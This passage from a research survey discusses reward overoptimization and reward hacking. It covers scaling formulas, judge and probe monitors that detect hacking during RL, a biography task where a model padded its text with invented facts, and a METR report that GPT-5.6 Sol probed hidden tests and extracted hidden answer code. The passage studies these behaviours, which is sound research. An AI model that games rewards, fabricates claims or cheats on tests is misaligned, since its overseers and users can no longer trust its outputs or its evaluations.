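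The same curve appeared in methods such as DPO, which use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score and found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well. Correcting for answer length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

The original study found that more training data for the proxy helped, but it had no clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If the proxy learns from $M$ comparisons and the policy may move by a KL divergence of at most $K$, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

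$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}.$$

They derived this from a simplified model of choosing among random rewards, then tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. It explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results for both best-of-$n$ sampling and a method that reweights the policy's outputs.

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further movement can't bring more real gain. More data also brings sharply diminishing returns, since going from 10,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 17%. The formula gives the best gain the data can support, so unlike the earlier formula, it levels off and doesn't predict how much a policy loses by moving too far.

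The studies also found similar results across policy sizes. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and exploitation grew similarly across the three sizes in the rubric experiments. With the entailment reward for summaries, by contrast, only the smallest model collapsed.

### Watching for hacking during training

A panel of three large models is too expensive for many training runs. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sample ten answers to each prompt, and measure how much less likely the policy is to produce those answers when the rubric is removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric.

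With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. The weak judge's own reward did not indicate that peak. But the gap treats answers that follow the rubric as the target, so it can't detect a flaw in the rubric itself. With the strong judge, for example, the gap kept shrinking while judges without the rubric came to prefer the original model.

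Another approach is to penalise hacking as it happens. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, tried this on a task close to the earlier claim-checking cases. Qwen3-4B wrote one-paragraph biographies, and a language model checked their claims against the opening part of the person's Wikipedia article. The reward added three scores between 0 and 1:

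- **Correctness:** the share of claims that the article supports.
- **Detail:** the number of claims divided by 15, up to a maximum of 1.
- **Quality:** a rating from a language-model judge.

A small penalty also discouraged very simple sentences. To create a loophole, the researchers doubled the weight on detail.

If a biography has four claims, two of them correct, adding a false fifth claim lowers correctness by 0.1 and raises detail by 0.067. The added claim lowers the reward by 0.033 when the two are weighted equally, but raises it by 0.033 when the weight on detail is doubled.

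Each monitor in the table below was either a language-model judge that read the biography or a probe (a small classifier run on the policy's internal activations). Figures for trained models are averages over ten runs.

| Training | Detail | Correctness | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Equal weights | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Detail doubled, no monitor | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
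| Detail doubled, basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Detail doubled, improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Detail doubled, basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Detail doubled, improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

Without a monitor, the model went from four or five claims per biography to about 14, of which only one or two were correct. It filled the text with exact dates, award years and invented examples. People who checked 25 biographies agreed with 88.5% of the claim checker's verdicts, so a faulty checker is unlikely to explain the drop in accuracy.

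The sum of the three scores hid the problem, as MedAgent-R1's composite did. Even with the scores weighted equally, the hallucinating model totaled 1.46, while the model trained with equal weights totaled at most 1.40.

The basic judge, which penalised any biography it flagged, didn't reduce hacking. In the improved version, the researchers used a more capable judge, lowered the threshold for flagging outputs, and replaced the 500 hardest subjects with easier ones. The rate of hacking fell from 86.2% to zero, mostly because of the better judge and the lower threshold. Still, correctness reached only 0.32, compared with 0.49 when the reward weights were equal, so correcting the reward worked better than monitoring a flawed one.

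The probe did badly in both versions. It detected 68% of the hacks in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged during reinforcement learning, and the improvements reduced hacking by just 9 points.

### Which behaviours are peculiar to faithfulness rewards?

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues sort these behaviours by what the model exploits: surface features of the text, shortcuts in its reasoning, weaknesses of the judge, or its environment. They place verbosity and flattery in the first group and fabricated reasoning in the second. They don't include shortening in their list of typical patterns, though it is one of the most common failures of faithfulness rewards.

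| Behaviour | With source-grounded rewards | With other rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Shortening | Half-length summaries from the smallest T5 model; answers cut from 74 to 14 words by a MiniCheck reward | Summaries of a few words after training on short exact answers |
| Verbosity | More general facts when the reward also counted supported claims | Medical answers almost three times as long with a rubric |
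| Flattery | Not reported | A known result of training on human or AI preferences |
| Fabricated reasoning | One sample in which a model claimed to have checked an address | Nearly twice the share of fabricated claims in a medical agent's summaries |

An entailment reward encourages shorter outputs because each extra statement could lower the score, whereas most rubric criteria encourage longer ones because each extra statement could raise it. Adding a term that rewards detail to a claim checker makes its incentives more like a rubric's.

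Flattery is less likely when a faithfulness metric is the only reward, because agreeing with the user raises the reward only if the source supports the user's claim. The researchers who used these metrics didn't test for flattery, though, and a judge that rates general quality could reintroduce it. Fabricated reasoning has mainly appeared when the reward covered only the final answer.

The survey's last group, exploiting the environment, has no counterpart in the faithfulness cases, because a summariser can change only the text that its metric scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, observed such exploitation when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, where the model could also act on the system around its task. In one task the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that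 contained the expected answer. METR also estimated the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours when cheating counted as failure, 71 hours when those attempts were discarded, and over 270 hours when cheating counted as success. METR considers none of these figures robust.
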